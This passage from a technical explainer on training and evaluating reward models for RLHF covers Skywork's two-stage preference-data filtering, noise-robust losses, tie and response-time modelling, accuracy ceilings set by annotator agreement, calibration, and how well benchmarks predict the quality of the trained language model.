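Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to a small initial dataset gave Skywork's researchers almost no improvement, so they built a filter in two stages.

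In the first stage, people and language models labelled up to a million pairs over eight rounds. People followed written criteria for each pair. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Fewer than 20 annotators took part over about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

After each round, the researchers trained a reward model and looked for new pairs similar to those it predicted poorly. For each pair where the model gave the human-checked preference a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. For the others, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is three pairs for p = 0.7 and one for p = 0.95. Language models labelled the new pairs, guided by similar examples that people had already labelled.

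The second stage involved no human labelling. The researchers trained a "gold" reward model only on human-checked labels. They kept a pair if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. The final dataset had 26 million pairs. For an experimental model, they also reversed some of the discarded pairs and added them back.

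The table shows average benchmark scores after the eighth round of the first stage, from an early version of the data:

| Training data | Without human guidance | With human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 72.2 | – |
| Filtered | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Filtered, plus reversed pairs | 74.5 | 83.0 |

Human guidance accounted for most of the difference, but the results also depended on what the annotators were given to work with. In a separate test, labels from people with written criteria and tools raised the average score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points for labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses.

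People who checked a sample from the second stage agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, they agreed with only 60% of the reversals, so such a filter would introduce two errors for every three it corrected.

The second stage also removes cycles, because every kept pair agrees with the gold model's scores. If a gold model ranked the five candidates in the earlier graph 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the filter would drop or reverse only 2→3, whether or not that preference was a mistake. The remaining preferences would be consistent, so they would not limit the gaps between the scores. Filtering can therefore make a reward model more confident as well as more accurate.

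### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer can change the loss instead of removing suspect pairs. Let ε be the assumed probability that a label is reversed, and let ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) be the ordinary log loss.

| Method | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| Smoothed target | (1 − ε) ℓ(d) + ε ℓ(−d) |
| Noise-corrected loss | [(1 − ε) ℓ(d) − ε ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε) |
| Flip model | −log[(1 − ε) σ(d) + ε σ(−d)] |

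The smoothed target uses the soft-label loss from earlier, with the same target for every pair. The noise-corrected loss subtracts the expected effect of the reversed labels, so that its average over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. The flip model calculates the probability of the recorded label, including the chance ε that it was reversed. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random amounts to a flip model with ε = 0.05. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets ε vary between pairs, which makes sense because some comparisons are harder than others.

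Suppose the arrow is 5→2 and candidates 1 to 5 have scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Candidate 5 is 3 points behind candidate 2, so d = −3 and σ(d) ≈ 0.05. The derivative of the smoothed loss with respect to d is σ(d) − (1 − ε), which is 0.05 − 0.8 = −0.75 when ε = 0.2. The derivative of the ordinary loss is −0.95. With either loss, gradient descent raises candidate 5's score relative to candidate 2's, but the smoothed loss has the smaller gradient.

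The same calculation for the other losses gives the forces below. The last column shows the best gap when three people choose one response and a fourth chooses the other.

| Loss, with ε = 0.2 | Force on 5→2 (d = −3) | Force on 1→2 (d = 1) | Gap for a 3-to-1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Smoothed target | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Noise-corrected | 1.29 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
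| Flip model | 0.12 | 0.18 | 2.40 |

Smoothing moves the scores closer together, while the other two methods move them apart. If a fifth of labels are reversed, a true preference of 92%, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.40, would produce a 3-to-1 vote.

Under the flip model, a label that the scores strongly contradict has little effect on training. The noise-corrected loss gives such a label more weight than the ordinary loss does, and relies on errors cancelling out across many labels. With only one label per pair, the errors may not cancel, and the loss on that pair then falls without limit as the gap between its two scores grows. The method therefore needs a penalty on large scores or early stopping.

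Some losses need no correction. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) always equals the same constant c, as with ℓ(d) = σ(−d). Reversing a share ε of the labels changes the expected loss to

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon\,\big(c - \ell(d)\big) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon c$$

As long as ε is below one half, the same scores minimise both versions. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) extends this result to some cases where the two directions have different error rates. But the scores no longer reflect the size of a majority. With σ(−d) as the loss, training on a 3-to-1 vote widens the gap without limit, just as training on a unanimous vote would.

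There is stronger published evidence for improving the training data than for modifying the loss function. Skywork's researchers compared reward models based on Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight language model. Their earlier model, trained with the ordinary loss, had the highest average score, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. They caution that this result may not hold for other models.

### Mistakes and minority views

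Correcting for errors counts some real minority preferences as mistakes. With ε = 0.2, if 25% of people prefer the less popular response, the flip model and the noise-corrected loss reduce their estimated share to 8%. If 15% prefer it, both methods count all their answers as errors, and the fitted gap is infinite.

Smoothing keeps the order but turns a 25% minority into 35% and a unanimous preference into an 80-20 split, so the scores no longer show which preferences people dispute.

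Dropping pairs removes their evidence, and reversing them counts the minority's answers as votes for the majority. Skywork's researchers acknowledge that their fixed criteria may not fully capture minority preferences. They also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs that annotators couldn't decide. One reason they avoided conflict was that, in early experiments, reward models trained on opposing preferences tended to learn superficial patterns such as text formatting.

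Repeated labels can help separate error from disagreement, but a few per pair aren't enough. MultiPref, a public dataset, has labels from four people for each comparison. If everyone has the same preference but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, four people disagree on 59% of comparisons and split evenly on 15%. If half the population firmly prefers each response and nobody makes mistakes, four people split evenly 38% of the time. An even split is only about 2.4 times as likely under real disagreement as under error alone.

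A developer can get better evidence by asking the same people again about a sample of the pairs that a filter has marked for removal or reversal. If the minority answers are stable, fitting separate scores for each group is better than correcting the labels.

### Ties and strength of preference

Developers often let annotators record ties and then discard them. InstructGPT's researchers encouraged ties between responses of similar quality but dropped them before training. To use ties, a developer can treat them as a third outcome:

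$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - c), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(c - d) - \sigma(-c - d), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-d - c)$$

This is the simplest case of Afsharrad and colleagues' interval model, with boundaries at −c and c. If c is 0.5 and two scores differ by 2, a recorded tie pulls the scores together with a loss gradient of 0.74. Counting the tie as half a preference in each direction gives a gradient of only 0.38.

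Graded labels can come from people or from another model. For INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, the language model GPT-4o rated how much better each preferred response was. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), these ratings determined each pair's weight in training.

Kaufmann and colleagues try to infer strength from information that developers may already have, such as response times. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, but some people are faster than others at everything. ResponseRank therefore ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as all those by one annotator. It fits the Plackett-Luce model to this ranking of comparisons, with each comparison's score gap as its strength. At the bottom of each ranking is an artificial item with a strength of zero, which encourages the gaps to be positive. For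 n comparisons in order from strongest to weakest, the loss is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{d_j}}{1 + \sum_{k \ge j} e^{d_k}}$$

With a single comparison, the ResponseRank loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. With more, it also compares their reward gaps. Suppose an annotator answers one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, and the model currently gives both a gap of 1. The Bradley-Terry loss would widen both gaps, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.27. ResponseRank widens the gap for the faster answer with a gradient of magnitude 0.58 and narrows the other with a gradient of magnitude 0.15.

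In simulations with informative response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. It performed poorly with the real response times in MultiPref, which has labels from 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that annotators spent much of the recorded time on other tasks, such as explaining their choices. Using annotators' own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

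The best signal was agreement among the four annotators, which raised the score by 3.0 points. With this signal, the method matched Bradley-Terry using about 30% fewer pairs. That saving doesn't justify collecting four labels per pair, but it is useful if the labels already exist. Agreement measures how widely people share a preference rather than how strongly they hold it. A comparison where all four annotators mildly agree counts as stronger than one where three passionately disagree with the fourth.

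### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

The basic test of a reward model is the share of held-out pairs that it orders as people did. The test data must be separate from the training data, so InstructGPT's researchers put all of each user's prompts in one or the other. Skywork's researchers removed training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt.

No model can predict random variation in people's answers, so agreement between annotators limits the accuracy it can reach:

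| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, annotators who labelled the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, a separate group of annotators | 77.3% |
| Researchers judging summaries in an earlier OpenAI project | 73% |
| Skywork, people without AI tools against checked labels, objective pairs | 81% |
| Skywork, people without AI tools against checked labels, subjective pairs | 76% |

A reward model's maximum accuracy at predicting people's preferences can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. If a share q of people give the more common answer to a comparison, two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², but a model that always predicts the more common answer is right with probability q. If q is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% implies a maximum accuracy of 84%. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the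 maximum is 72.6%.

A reward model with 75% accuracy on such data could therefore be close to perfect or have much left to learn. Collecting several labels for each test pair helps show which is true. If q is 0.84 for every pair and the test label is the majority of three votes, the accuracy ceiling rises to 93%.

Accuracy also depends on what people are judging. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trained a separate small reward model for each of five qualities. Held-out accuracy was 78% for verbosity, 65% for complexity, 61% for correctness, 60% for helpfulness and 59% for coherence. Verbosity is probably the easiest of these to recognise from the text, so a model trained on overall preferences may rely on it too much.

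### Checking confidence and breaking down results

A reward model is *calibrated* if, among pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance of winning, that response wins 80% of the time. Suppose responses that score 2 points higher than their rivals win 73% of the time instead of the predicted 88%. If the model overstates every gap by the same factor, halving all the scores corrects the probabilities without changing any ranking.

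A reward model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about particular groups. If half of users choose short answers 90% of the time and the other half choose them 30% of the time, a model that predicts 60% for everyone is perfectly calibrated on average but off by 30 percentage points for each group. Developers should report accuracy and calibration separately for each group they can identify.

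They should also separate close pairs from clear ones. In the repeated judgments described earlier, people were less consistent when they had called one response only slightly better. By the calculation above, this means no model can exceed 85% accuracy on the clear pairs or 71% on the close ones. A model with 70% accuracy on close pairs may have almost no room to improve on them.

Breaking results down by style can reveal that a model is judging the wrong thing. RM-Bench, a benchmark of small differences in content, includes pairs where both responses have the same style and pairs where the wrong response has the better style:

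| Reward model | Same style | Wrong response has better style |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The earlier Skywork model did worse than guessing when style and content pointed in opposite directions.

### Current benchmarks

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses seven benchmarks. The table compares its 8B model, trained on the 26 million filtered pairs, with INF-ORM, which had the highest average score among earlier open reward models.

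| Benchmark | What it tests | INF-ORM, 70B | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 comparisons on chat, safety and reasoning | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with one correct response out of four | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference | About 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | Responses with checkable answers | 64.4 | 83.4 |
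| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of task | 70.5 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | Small differences in content, with varying style | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | Difficult questions with checkable answers | 70.2 | 80.0 |

The two models score almost the same on the original RewardBench, but differ by 8 to 19 points on the other six benchmarks. The newer benchmarks were still in use when *Diffusion Reward Models* appeared in September 2026. Adding the reversed pairs to Skywork's training data raised the average score across all seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

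Scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. PPE Preference, where the 8B model scored lowest, uses individual human votes, so the highest achievable score is lower than on tests with checkable answers. All seven benchmarks treat one answer as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (2026) instead tests whether reward models can handle a range of preferences.

### Predicting the quality of the trained language model

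Benchmark scores predict well how a reward model will perform when it picks the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on this task, with 16 responses per prompt. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

The results of reinforcement learning are harder to predict from benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues also trained language models with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 69 on the benchmark produced similarly good language models. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse language models because they had started from a different model than the one being trained or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

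Other experiments also found that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can be only weakly related to the results of training with it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning in several languages. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on a new benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%.

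*R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, correlated only weakly (0.37) with the quality of the language models trained with them. A measure that also checked the reward models' reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. However, the accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and a range this narrow makes a weak correlation more likely.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* why accuracy can mislead. In a simplified model of training, a response's logit (its log-probability before normalisation) changes at the rate

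$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where π(y) is the response's current probability and r̄ is the average reward. An error on a response that the language model almost never produces therefore has little effect. An error on a common response can matter a great deal, and may even help.

Suppose a language model gives a mediocre response 60% of the time, a bad one 30% of the time and an excellent one 10% of the time, with true rewards of 0.6, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.46. The mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.084 and the excellent one's at 0.054, so training at first favours the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response 0, the average falls to 0.1. The mediocre response's logit then shrinks, and the excellent one's grows at 0.09. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that account for such effects. These usually predicted the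 results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

A reward model can also have weaknesses that appear only when a language model is trained against it. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7B reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72B reward model. The largest reward model gave the best results on Arena-Hard, but a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better language model.

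Skywork's researchers trained two language models with four of their reward models. The last two columns show the language models' average scores on four tests of response quality:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B after training | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
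| V2, 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The average of seven benchmarks ranks the reward models in the same order as the training results, but RewardBench alone does not. The Llama model scored 33.2 before reinforcement learning and lower after training with the earlier 8B reward model, even though that reward model got 93% on RewardBench. The comparison somewhat favours the V2 models, because the prompts for reinforcement learning came from Skywork's own pool of preference data.

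Before reinforcement learning, a developer can use a range of benchmarks to rule out weak reward models. To choose among the rest, it is safer to run short training trials on the language model they want to improve and have people compare the results.
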